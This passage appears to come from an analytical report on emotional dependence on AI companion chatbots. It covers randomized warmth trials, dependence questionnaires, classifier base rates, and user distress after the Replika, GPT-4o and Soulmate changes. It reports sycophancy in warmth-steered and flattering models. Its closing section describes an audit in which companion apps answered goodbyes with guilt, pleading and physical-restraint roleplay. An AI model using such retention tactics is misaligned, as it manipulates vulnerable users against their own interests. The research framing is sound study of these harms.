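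Liking and separation distress both peaked at a moderate dose of relationship-seeking, around 0.5, and declined when the chatbot became effusive. The typical model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as a dose of 0.27, so ordinary assistants are already fairly close to the level at which people become most attached.

Emotional topics raised reliance by 8.6 points, compared with 2.7 for warmth. Reliance here means wanting to talk to the chatbot between sessions and acting on what it said. Memory had little effect on most measures, although people noticed it. Participants who were already heavy users of AI reported 11.4 points more separation distress than those who had rarely or never used it, but Kirk and colleagues found no sign that combining warmth with emotional topics affected these heavy users more than other participants.

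The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional or social health, though they improved people's mood slightly after each chat, by an amount that shrank over the month. People assigned emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned policy, by 0.09 standard deviations. Compared with the single-session group, the people who discussed policy had improved, while those who discussed emotional topics had not deteriorated. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional chats took up time people could have spent on something more beneficial, rather than harming them directly.

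### From an odds ratio to a number needed to harm

Averages can hide strong individual reactions, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated each participant's trends in liking and in separation distress, their proxy for wanting. They grouped participants by whether each trend went up or down.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| Liking fell | 23.4% | 19.1% |

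The researchers treated the 23.4% whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signs of dependency. They expressed the added risk from a warm chatbot as the number needed to harm, which is how many people must be exposed for one more person to be harmed.

| Comparison | Odds ratio | Number needed to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Warm chatbot or cold chatbot | 1.32 | 20 |
| Emotional topics or policy | 1.22 | 28 |
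| Warm chatbot and emotional topics, or cold chatbot and policy | 1.63 | 12 |

An odds ratio is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. In the month-long trial, 43.9% of people said goodbye, which gives odds of 0.439/0.561, or 0.78. In the single-session trial, 28.0% did, which gives odds of 0.39. The odds ratio is therefore about 2, but people were only about 1.6 times as likely to say goodbye. To convert an odds ratio into a number of people, readers need to know how common the outcome was in the comparison group.

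For a baseline risk $p_0$ and an odds ratio $OR$, the risk among exposed people is

$$p_1 = \frac{OR \times \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}}{1 + OR \times \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}}, \qquad \text{and} \qquad NNH = \frac{1}{p_1 - p_0}.$$

Suppose that 21% of people with a cold chatbot show the dependency profile, a baseline that fits the published figures. The calculation for a warm chatbot is then:

1. The baseline odds are 0.21/0.79, or 0.266.
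2. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 1.32 gives odds of 0.351.
3. Converting back to a risk gives 0.351/1.351, or 26%.
4. The risk has risen by 5 percentage points, and 1/0.05 is 20.

If only 2% of people had the profile to begin with, the same odds ratio would give a number needed to harm of about 160. Kirk and colleagues' figure of 20 therefore should not be applied to a rarer and more serious harm, such as dependence that needs treatment.

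On these figures, 26 in every 100 people with a warm chatbot have the profile, and 21 of them would have had it with a cold one. So an investigator who finds the profile in one user cannot conclude that the chatbot's warmth caused it.

### How far the trials reach

Kirk and colleagues measured proxies for dependence. Everyone had the same schedule of short chats, so nobody could show compulsion by chatting more than they meant to. Separation distress rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Many people feel a little sad when any daily routine ends, and some of the 23.4% may have felt only that. The profile analysis was exploratory and used one-sided tests, which look for an effect in only one direction. The result for emotional topics (p = 0.037) would miss the usual 0.05 threshold on a two-sided test.

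The participants were paid members of the general public, and the researchers chose the chatbot for them. Someone who has spent eight months with a character she wrote herself may be far more attached than they were, or may have settled into a comfortable habit. The trials also used only one model, much smaller than the leading ones. Steering it towards warmth made it more inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear, and this sycophancy may account for part of the effect.

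Despite these limits, this is the best evidence that a design choice can increase attachment without a matching benefit to health. Because participants were assigned to chatbots at random, the result cannot be explained by people prone to attachment choosing the warmer one. The evidence is much weaker on how many people become dependent in the sense that matters for classifying harm.

### Questionnaires

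The obvious way to measure an individual user's emotional dependence is to ask her about it. Chen and colleagues used their interviews to develop the Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI), a set of 20 statements that people rate from 1 to 5. The statements cover emotional realism (the sense that the connection is genuine), separation anxiety, emotional investment and romantic intimacy. In a survey of 673 Chinese users, people who saw AI as a tool or assistant averaged 2.23, those who saw it as a confidant 3.59, and those who saw it as a friend, partner or relative 4.17.

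Scores correlated more strongly with the share of a person's chats that were emotional (r = 0.44) than with daily chatting time (r = 0.27), which supports separating attachment from heavy use. But a high score is not evidence of dependence. Chen and colleagues deliberately treat bonding as neither healthy nor unhealthy, and people with higher scores were also more likely to say that the AI made their lives feel meaningful. The final version also has no reverse-worded statements, so people who tend to agree with everything will score too high.

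The LLM-D12 comes closer to measuring dependence. Six of its statements cover relying on a chatbot for tasks and decisions (instrumental dependency), and six cover relying on it for company (relationship dependency). *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 386 people in Spain who used a chatbot almost daily or felt they depended on one. On a scale from 1 to 6, they scored much higher on sharing details of their private lives (2.90 on average) than on feeling less alone in a way that reduced their need to talk to others (1.68).

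This difference between statements matters more than the total score. *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026) explains what each statement measures. The statement about needing others less measures social substitution, which is relevant to exclusivity. Two statements from the instrumental half, about feeling uneasy or less confident when deciding without the chatbot, are relevant to judgment. No statement covers trying to stop and failing.

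Researchers can measure compulsion with scales based on addiction, such as the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, whose 11 items cover withdrawal, loss of control and conflict with the rest of life. Tran and colleagues object that these scales usually produce a single severity score, so a person who works intensively with AI and a person who uses it to cope with loneliness may get the same score. The objection is fair, but researchers can address it by using another kind of scale as well, while keeping the questions about compulsion.

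An investigator would want to know whether the woman in the outage example had tried to sleep without the conversation, whom else she confided in and whether she still trusted her own decisions. Her call to her sister counts against exclusivity, since it shows she had someone else to turn to. Her missed day of work shows how badly the outage affected her, but is not by itself a sign of dependence. Her answers would be more useful if somebody had asked her the same questions before the outage, because people who have just lost something may overstate or understate how much they needed it.

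### Reading donated conversations

People do not always notice their own habits, so another approach is to read what they wrote to the chatbot. Nguyen and colleagues used conversations that adult Replika and Character.AI users had donated to researchers. They excluded transcripts that were purely fictional roleplay, because a character's despair reveals little about the user who wrote it, and kept 114 transcripts from 110 people.

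The researchers used earlier research to list 14 behaviours that might indicate overreliance and, separately, 35 kinds of relational harm, meaning harm that arises within or through the relationship with the AI. Three to five people independently read each transcript and labelled each message, and the researchers kept a label only if a majority agreed on it. Agreement was good for most labels, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

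At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, and observable harm appeared in 10.5% (12 conversations). Typical harms were sadness and distress over something in the relationship. One man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it replied by asking his name. Another user repeatedly brought her relationship problems to a character and told it that she would hold it responsible if a breakup went badly.

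The 63.2% is not the share of users who were dependent. Most of these conversations qualified because the user treated the chatbot as a genuine companion, which happened in 58 of the 72, or shared details of private life, which happened in 35. Both are compatible with a harmless attachment. Behaviours closer to dependence were rarer:

| Behaviour | Conversations, out of 114 |
|---|---|
| Letting the chatbot judge emotional questions | 13 |
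| Claiming that only the chatbot could meet a need | 5 |
| Saying that there was no need to talk to others | 5 |
| Returning compulsively | 1 |

The count for compulsion may be low only because transcripts are a poor place to look for it. Among users whose messages had usable dates, half had donated a history that covered less than about two and a half hours, which is too short to show a habit forming. Transcripts also leave out anything the user did not mention, such as a skipped dinner.

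Nguyen and colleagues recorded behaviour and harm separately to see how often they occurred together. The separation is incomplete, because their list of harms includes dependency and attachment, and dependency was the second most common harm they recorded. When a user who relies on a chatbot for comfort is also labelled as harmed by dependency, the two findings are partly the same observation. The transcripts do support the more modest conclusion that people often confide in and trust a companion without visible harm.

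### Teenagers' accounts

Kirk's and Nguyen's participants were all adults. Evidence about teenagers' overreliance comes largely from what they write online, and the study by Namvarpour and colleagues is the most extensive here. They searched 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities for terms linked to attachment and overuse, then used a language model to identify posts probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds. They then grouped 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts by theme.

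Some accounts describe clear benefits. One user found it less awkward to try out new pronouns with a chatbot than with a person, and another rehearsed romantic conversations and then told a crush how he felt. Other accounts describe losing control over sleep, schoolwork or friendships. One user had a panic attack after waking up to find the site down. A few users had trouble remembering whether an event had happened in a chat or in real life, or felt their own personality drifting towards a character they played.

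These accounts show what dependence can look like at that age, but not how common it is. The researchers searched for distress and overuse, and favoured such passages when choosing quotations. They also used a model to infer age from clues such as mentions of parents and exams, so even a correct label meant only that a post read like a teenager's. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of those the model labelled as teenage were labelled correctly, but it missed about a quarter of the posts that should have had the label.

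The accounts suggest that asking a young user what she has stopped doing is more useful than asking how many hours she spends with the chatbot. They also suggest that she can feel guilt or grief even if she knows the character is artificial.

### Classifiers and the problem of rare conditions

Large services have too many users to interview and too many messages for people to read, so companies run classifiers, programs that label conversations automatically. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI is concerned about patterns such as exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

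That is 1,500 people for every million weekly users, far below Nguyen and colleagues' 63.2%. The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. OpenAI counted users who showed a serious pattern, on a general assistant that most people use for help with a task. Nguyen and colleagues counted conversations with companion characters and included behaviour as ordinary as talking about one's private life. Neither figure can be used as the rate of emotional dependence on AI.

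Rarity creates a further difficulty for anyone who wants to act on an individual flag. OpenAI's announcement gives no error rates for its classifier, so suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the people who are dependent, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it correctly passes over 99% of the people who are not. Suppose also that 0.15% of users really are dependent. Among 100,000 users:

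1. 150 are dependent, and the detector flags 135 of them.
2. 99,850 are not dependent, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, or about 999.
3. The detector flags about 1,134 people in all, and is right about 135 of them.

A flag is therefore correct about 12% of the time, or for roughly one flagged user in eight. In general,

$$P(\text{dependent} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}.$$

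The company could still truthfully say that its detector was correct for 99% of all users, since nearly all of them are not dependent and receive no flag. Catching every dependent user would raise the share of correct flags only to 13%, while cutting false alarms to one in a thousand non-dependent users would raise it to 57%. Screening a group in which dependence is more common would also raise it. If one in five of the people who write to customer support about their use were dependent, 96% of those the original detector flagged in that group would be dependent.

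Nguyen and colleagues' classifiers show how a laboratory test can hide this problem. They asked openly available language models to detect each of the 14 behaviours and got satisfactory results for 12, but one message in five in the test sets contained the behaviour. The best classifier was very good at detecting claims that only the chatbot could meet a need, yet such claims occurred in about one message in 800 in the real conversations. The researchers acknowledge that precision in the test does not predict precision in use. Every classifier missed compulsive return and having no need to talk to others, which are among the behaviours closest to dependence.

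Expert review would remove some false alarms, though experts disagree too. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable. Judging whether a user is dependent is probably no easier.

In the example above, a company that took the character away from everyone its detector flagged would take it from about 999 people who were not dependent and 135 who were. Those 135 are also the people most likely to suffer from the loss. Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive actions should require stronger evidence, and that an automated flag alone should never justify a drastic one. A single flag might justify having the chatbot ask for the user's view before it offers advice, which would do very little harm to someone wrongly flagged. Restricting an account or contacting a third party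 would require a pattern lasting weeks, a human reviewer and preferably a conversation with the user.

To look for a pattern of emotional dependence over weeks, a provider has to keep and analyse some of the most intimate things people write. The provider could also use these records to identify the customers least able to leave, so Nguyen and colleagues want providers to collect as little as possible, tell users about the monitoring and give them some control over it.

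## Tracing distress to an outage, an update or a closure

A user who is upset on the night a chatbot fails may be upset for another reason, such as a quarrel with a friend or weeks of bad sleep. An investigator who knows how the user relied on the chatbot still has to find out what happened to the service, what the user lost, and whether they would have been just as unhappy if it had kept running.

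### What each disruption takes from the user

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 occasions since February 2023 on which a companion already in use changed or disappeared. In 11, users lost a whole service, character or model. In the others, the companion remained but had a new model, a missing feature, less conversation, fewer permitted subjects or one fewer means of access. Safety concerns or outside rules led to 15 of the events, business reasons to 11 and ordinary product development to five, with one event counted twice.

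The list covers only changes that somebody decided on, so it has no outages. Setting one outage beside four well-documented changes shows how much the losses differ:

| Disruption | Cause | Warning | What users lost | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI outage, June 2025 | Service failure | None | Access | Yes, when the service returned |
| Replika's removal of erotic roleplay, February 2023 | Order from Italy's data protection regulator | None | Sexual roleplay and, for many, a familiar personality | In March, for people who had joined before February |
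| GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | New product | OpenAI advertised GPT-5, but some users said they had no notice of losing GPT-4o | A familiar personality | Within days, for paying users |
| Final retirement of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | Little remaining use, according to OpenAI | 15 days | A familiar personality | No |
| Closure of Soulmate, September 2023 | Changes at the company | About a week | The whole character | No, though some users rebuilt theirs elsewhere |

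A company can also take away old conversations and leave the rest of the app in place. Chai, a companion app, tested a limit that hid messages more than 14 days old, and users objected that they liked to reread and resume old conversations. A ban on a group of users, such as Character.AI's ban on minors, removes that group's access but leaves the characters in place for everyone else. Companies can also give different amounts of warning under the same rule. When new Chinese regulations took effect in July 2026, Qwen removed its companions that day, while Doubao gave users three months, according to Sixth Tone.

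An outage does not change the companion's personality, so distress during one must have another cause. After an update, the app still works, but the replies seem to come from someone else. In Lee and colleagues' study of people with ChatGPT companions, model updates stood out among the outside influences that could upset the relationship.

Users sometimes notice a change that the company does not acknowledge. In June 2024, people on Character.AI complained that their characters had become curt, repetitive and interchangeable. The company told 404 Media that it had made no major changes, but that some users might have encountered a test version (*'No Bot is Themselves Anymore'*). An investigator therefore needs the company's record of which version each user had on which day, because there may be no other way to tell an update from a run of bad replies.

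The same doubt applies to the most famous complaint of this kind, that the models after GPT-4o were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) notes that people had argued about this for months without any published study measuring it. A user can grieve over a change she has misperceived, but an investigator who records "the update made the character cold" is making a claim about the software that needs to be tested.

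### The Character.AI outage

The UK AI Security Institute followed posts on Character.AI's Reddit forum over several days. People normally wrote about 33 posts an hour. During an outage on 10 June 2025, the rate rose to more than 30 times that, and the posts became much more negative. Many writers described what they saw as withdrawal, including anxiety, depression and restlessness. Others said they were losing sleep or neglecting their responsibilities, and some asked other users for support.

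The surge in posts is weaker evidence of distress than it looks. People go to a forum during an outage to find out whether the service is down for everyone, and those who would have been chatting with a character have time to post. An outage at any popular service would probably cause a spike in posts, and the institute did not report one from another service for comparison.

The numbers are also small next to the size of the forum, which had about 2.5 million users. Thirty times 33 is about 1,000 posts an hour, so even if every post came from a different person, only about one user in 2,500 posted in that hour. Other users may have been just as upset without posting, but we can't tell from the surge how many were.

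The descriptions of withdrawal are better evidence, since people do not usually report being restless and neglecting their work because a video site is down. But the institute does not say how many there were. Its full report mentions "large numbers" of such posts, while its shorter summary, *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, attributes symptoms only to "some" of the people posting. The outage shows that a few hours without access can severely distress some users, but the number affected could be anywhere from dozens to many thousands.

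### Updates that change a character

Julian De Freitas, whose work on loneliness and attachment appears above, has studied two updates in detail. The first followed a February 2023 order from Italy's data protection authority, which told Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing the risk to minors. Replika removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere without telling them. Characters that had flirted the day before now replied with requests to change the subject. The second update was the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, which reportedly made ChatGPT colder and less flattering.

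Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that De Freitas and his colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums. Posts expressing sadness or anger about a loss also became more common. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become someone else. About 20% of these loss posts on the Replika forums and 15% on the ChatGPT forums also mentioned mental health, in words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

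These are shares of posts, and the people posting may not have been the same before and after the update. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, an earlier paper by De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), reports that posts rose from 93 a day to 374. Negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. Much of the new negativity may have come from people who had been content with Replika and had never felt a need to write about it. Their posts would still be a reaction to the update, but the change in shares does not mean that a quarter of users went from happy to unhappy.

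The size of the measured change also depends on the method. The counts in the earlier paper imply that negative posts rose from about 25% of the total to 38%, half the rise in the later paper for the same update. The two analyses presumably selected or labelled posts differently. The share of negative posts clearly rose, but it is uncertain by how much.

The earlier paper has two useful controls. The daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points in 2023 but fell by one point across the same dates in 2022, so the time of year does not explain the increase. The share also fell by four points when Replika released a different update in June 2023, so users were not just complaining about updates in general.

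De Freitas and colleagues also read 100 posts that their software had labelled as sad. Of these, 65 explicitly expressed sadness, 60 linked it to changes in the user's Replika, and 40 linked it to losing the Replika completely. Some posts that the software labelled as joyful were jokes, ironic remarks or fond memories of the old character. Posts with mental health terms rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321. On this evidence, some users were grieving and many more were angry customers, though a user could be both.

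### Does it feel like losing someone?

De Freitas and colleagues tried to separate grief from annoyance by asking about each. They had 120 Replika users imagine that various things had ceased to exist and rate how disappointed and frustrated they would be. They then asked whether the users would mourn the loss and find that life had less meaning. This order let people express ordinary disappointment first, so that they would be less likely to exaggerate their mourning to make a complaint.

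The users expected to be about as disappointed by losing Replika as by losing their favourite app (both about 75 out of 100), but they expected to mourn Replika more. Their expected mourning averaged 64 for Replika, 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. After a real disruption, an investigator could ask someone about both disappointment and mourning. High disappointment with little mourning would suggest that the person was a dissatisfied customer.

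Their experiments also looked at what makes people mourn a companion that still answers. They asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Some read that the companion would behave as before, and others that it had become cold and lost interest in them. When users could not undo the update, the mourning they expected averaged 8 for the unchanged companion and 51 for the cold one. The option to return to the old version lowered the average for the cold companion to 39.

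De Freitas and colleagues think that people mourn because they no longer see the companion as the same individual. In another experiment, with 302 users, people expected to mourn more (21, compared with 14 for no change) even if the companion only got better at understanding language, and much more (40) if it could also talk to thousands of other people and be in love with hundreds of them. A company can therefore cause a sense of loss with an update that its engineers consider an improvement.

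Because the researchers randomly assigned the scenarios, the difference in wording must have caused the difference in answers. However, participants were predicting how they would feel, and people often misjudge this. The explanation about identity is less certain than the effect. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to believe that a companion has become someone else, and people who were upset for another reason may have been more likely to say that it had.

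### The protests over GPT-4o

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, people campaigned on X under the hashtag #Keep4o to get the old model back. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 of their English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% expressed reliance on it for work or other tasks. These figures include the 6% that expressed both, and about two-thirds of posts expressed neither. The posts came from only 381 accounts, an average of about four each, so a few people who posted often could have shifted these percentages considerably.

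Many people objected to having no say in the change. Lai searched for posts that described it as forced or imposed and found 31. About half also used the language of rights, consent or fairness, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. The language of grief and friendship was about as common in the first group (13%) as in the second (14%). Thirty-one posts are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that indignation and grief are separate reactions, and that an investigator should not treat a demand for the old model as a sign of bereavement. Many posts do not reveal a motive. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), another study of the campaign, codes an appeal to sign the petition as giving no explicit reason.

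OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed time to move their creative work and others preferred its warmth. By then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day. They were probably the people most attached to it, since the others had already switched models. Averages over all users would hide almost any effect on this group.

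Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* reported that some users were mourning GPT-4o, despite OpenAI's assurance that newer models had kept its warmth. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company had used feedback about GPT-4o to shape GPT-5.1, which it retired from ChatGPT on 11 March. Someone who had switched to GPT-5.1 in February would have lost a second model within four weeks.

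### The closure of Soulmate

Soulmate, an app for creating AI companions, closed permanently in September 2023. Users learned of the closure several days in advance. Jaime Banks, who studies communication between people and machines at Syracuse University, noticed them discussing it online and obtained ethical approval for a study within about a day. This let her question people shortly before and shortly after they lost their companions, which researchers can rarely do.

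About sixty users answered Banks's open-ended questions. Most described the loss as a death, literally or metaphorically, and many tried to recreate the character on another service. One man, whom Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* calls Mike, said he felt he was losing the love of his life. The users knew they had been talking to software, but they told Banks that their feelings about the connection were real.

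A few users were only disappointed, while others were deeply distraught, according to Syracuse University. In Lai's summary of Banks's findings, users who thought of their companion as an idea or a set of data could try to move it, but those who thought of it as part of the app had lost it for good.

Banks recruited people through a forum where they were already discussing the closure, and those who cared most were surely the most likely to reply. Her study is therefore good evidence of what grief over a companion is like, but it doesn't measure how many Soulmate users felt it. It also began after people had heard about the closure, so it cannot show how they were doing before.

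### Separating grief from annoyance

Everyone dislikes losing something they use, so a rise in complaints is not enough to show that losing a companion is a special kind of loss. The most useful comparison would be with an equally popular service that is not a companion and that failed in a similar way. If $C$ is the share of distressed users of the companion and $S$ the share for the other service, the distress that is particular to companions is

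$$(C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}) - (S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}).$$

The two updates De Freitas studied allow a rough comparison between a companion and an ordinary product. The share of posts that were negative rose by 25 percentage points for Replika and 13 for ChatGPT, a difference of 12 points. But Replika's update removed sexual roleplay overnight, while ChatGPT's replaced a model. ChatGPT is also a poor stand-in for an ordinary product, because some of its users had companions on it too. And the share of negative posts doesn't show how many people were distressed. A comparison with, say, a music service that lost a popular feature would be more convincing.

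The other service should not have characters of its own. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) describes how players who were still looking after their virtual pets protested online when Electronic Arts closed its game Pet Society in 2013. Comparing a companion app with such a game would make the companion's effect look small only because people had bonded with both.

Do and colleagues have come closest to a comparison on a large scale. They collected 7.1 million posts and comments from forums about companion services, covering 19 of their 30 events, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after it. Software then labelled each post for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and scored the emotional tone of words associated with grief. In simplified form, they modelled each daily measure as

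$$y_t = a + bt + \text{controls}_t + D_t(\theta + \psi t),$$

where $t$ is the number of days since the event and $D_t$ is 0 before it and 1 afterwards. The terms $a + bt$ describe the level and trend that the forum already had. The jump on the day of the event is $\theta$, and $\psi$ shows whether the measure then climbs or falls back. The controls are the same measures on forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, which would pick up a stressful week in the news.

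After an average event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. These changes are small in absolute terms. If 2% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 2.2% would have done so afterwards. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is uncertain enough that the true change could be zero. Stress began to decline within the two weeks.

Alexa had no disruption on those dates, so these controls cannot account for ordinary annoyance. Do and colleagues partly account for it by comparing events that took away something people needed for the relationship, such as a model or romantic conversation, with milder ones that caused inconvenience or worse replies. They included the milder events only if users had visibly complained, so both groups of users were annoyed, and the difference between them should be closer to a measure of loss. The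 more serious events multiplied the odds of suicidal language by a further 1.46 and of lonely language by a further 1.35.

This is the best evidence so far that such distress goes beyond ordinary complaint, but it covers only nineteen events, and the milder ones were a minority. Because the study included only events that drew visible complaints, the average effects describe controversial changes, not changes in general. The software was trained on forums such as one for people contemplating suicide, and it might misclassify "they killed him" as a sign of danger when the writer is only angry about an update. Such language would be more common after a character vanishes. Oddly, the words associated with grief also became more positive in tone after the serious events, perhaps because people were sharing fond memories like those De Freitas and colleagues found.

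Reading posts closely can reveal differences that word counts miss. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, found that people who named the companion and called it a partner tended to write about heartbreak, whereas those who spoke of it as a tool wrote about poor service. Some users also applied words such as "death" to a change they expected to reverse, so those words were less informative than they seem.

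### What people were like before and afterwards

Forum posts often don't show how each person was doing before the disruption. A user whose life was already getting worse might have posted about despair anyway, and the update might only have given her something to post about. Following the same people for a long time addresses this problem. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) did this for the start of companion use. It compared nearly 2,000 Replika users' posts from the year before they first mentioned the app with their posts from the year after, and with posts by similar people (Aalto University, *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*). It found more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts after people took up Replika.

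If that decline is real, people on these forums may have been getting steadily worse for months before the update, and a simple before-and-after comparison would count part of that decline as an effect of the update. Do and colleagues allow for each forum's existing trend, but not for each person's.

Nobody has followed users for long enough afterwards to tell annoyance from grief. De Freitas and colleagues tracked Replika's forums for nearly a month, and posts stayed unusually negative throughout. Annoyance should fade once people find another product or the service returns. Grief may last longer, and for a few people it could become an illness. A clinician would have to interview them to diagnose it, because counting how often people write "depressed" can't establish that they are ill.

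Companies are better placed than outsiders to settle much of this. Character.AI told 404 Media that it was always testing small changes to its features. If a company gave a new version to randomly chosen users first, it could ask both them and users of the old version how they were sleeping and feeling before the change, a week later and three months later. Random assignment would keep differences between people who post on forums and people who do not from biasing the comparison. The test could still harm users, since the company would be deliberately altering companions that people love, so it would need users' consent.

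### Two links in the causal chain

A disruption can cause severe distress only if the user is already attached to the chatbot or dependent on it. The causal chain therefore has two steps, one from the chatbot's design to the user's attachment or dependence, and another from the disruption to her distress. The experiments with adjustable warmth described above concern the first step. Outages, updates and closures provide evidence about the second, but little about how the attachment or dependence arose.

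Reliance on a chatbot can be a problem even when the service is working, and a disruption can cause very little harm. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) describes teenagers who chose to quit Character.AI and then felt empty or guilty, as if they had abandoned the characters. By contrast, one of the Character.AI users who told 404 Media that her characters had deteriorated said that it was a pity but that she had other hobbies.

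Zhu and colleagues summarise a case that has both links. A socially isolated user had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion over more than a year. An update then made the companion distant, and the user felt rejected, grieved, and then left. The case needs to be recorded as both "emotional dependence", to cover the year of growing reliance, and "harm from an update", to cover the company's decision to change the character.

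To establish that a grieving user was dependent, an investigator needs evidence from before the disruption, because people also grieve for friends they relied on in healthy ways. Some of Banks's participants may have had a bond that did them good until it ended. One woman whom Semafor interviewed was already working with a therapist to reduce her time with her ChatGPT companion from 15 hours a day to eight, which is evidence of a problem whether or not OpenAI ever retired the model.

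The two links may have different causes, and different people may be responsible for them. Replika sold romantic relationships to subscribers, and then a regulator's order led it to withdraw part of what it had sold. OpenAI gave a general assistant a warm manner and later replaced that assistant. On Character.AI, users wrote the characters, and the servers failed by accident. A single label for the whole chain, such as "unintended", would be wrong about at least one link in most of these cases.

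In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and withdrew it within days. The release could have strengthened some people's attachment, and the withdrawal could have upset the same people. Knowing when a user's distress began would help show which change affected them.

An outage is easier to date than an update, which may reach users gradually. For the woman who lay awake when her companion app failed, the investigator can compare the hours of the outage with her usual bedtime, and ask how she slept the night before and the night after the service returned. One bad night between two good ones would suggest that the outage was the cause. If she had been awake until three all week, the outage explains much less, even if she sincerely blames it. Neither pattern would show why she needed the conversation to fall asleep. The app may have been designed to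 bring her back every evening, or she may have formed a bedtime habit that a radio programme could have served equally well.

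## Deciding whether a harm was intended, foreseen or unforeseen

Suppose an investigator has established that the outage kept the woman in the example awake, and that the app's evening messages had helped form the habit she could not sleep without. The investigator still has to decide whether anyone intended this. A yes-or-no answer would leave out whether the operator foresaw the harm. One operator might never have imagined that a user could lose sleep over a character, while another might have read a warning about it and launched anyway. Neither intended the harm, but most people would hold the second more responsible.

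### Five grades of intent

| Grade | Meaning | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at | Someone responsible wanted the effect for its own sake | Stated goals, training objectives, staff targets |
| Used as a means | Someone chose the effect because it would bring about something else they wanted | Instructions that call for it, or a business plan that would fail without it |
| Foreseen and accepted | Someone expected the effect and went ahead, but did not need it | Internal warnings, or earlier incidents that the decision-makers knew about |
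| Foreseeable but not looked for | Nobody responsible expected it, but reasonable care would have revealed it | Published research, incidents at other companies, a cheap test that nobody ran |
| Unforeseeable | Reasonable care would not have revealed it | No earlier cases, and careful tests that found nothing |

Under the definitions given at the start, effects in the top two rows are intended and the rest are unintended.

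The hardest distinction to draw is between using an effect and merely accepting it. It helps to imagine that the effect had not occurred but everything else had gone to plan, and to ask whether the plan would still have worked. Suppose a company messages users at bedtime to get them into the habit of opening its app. Without the habit, the messages would have failed, so the habit is a means. The plan would still have worked if everyone had slept well, so lost sleep is a side effect.

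A grade applies to one effect of one decision on a particular date. An unchanged design can move up the table, because a company that keeps it after credible reports of harm has made a new decision with more knowledge. A company's actions after the first reports are therefore good evidence of whether it intended or foresaw later harm, but weaker evidence of what it intended at launch.

A/B tests, in which a company gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results, can be more informative than training objectives because they show what the company knew about each version when it picked one. A company that saw complaints rise along with session length and released the longer-session version anyway accepted the increase in complaints. If it measured only session length, the test shows that it was aiming for longer sessions and didn't check for other effects.

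### Companions that resist a goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that users said goodbye to the chatbot before closing the app in between 12% and 23% of conversations across three collections, and more often in long ones. The researchers then audited six popular companion apps. For each app, a language model played the user 200 times, each time exchanging four pairs of messages with a character and then saying goodbye. Two of the researchers checked the replies for attempts to keep the user there, such as guilt, pleading or the promise of a secret.

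Such attempts appeared in 59% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced none. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In some replies, the character described physically holding the user back.

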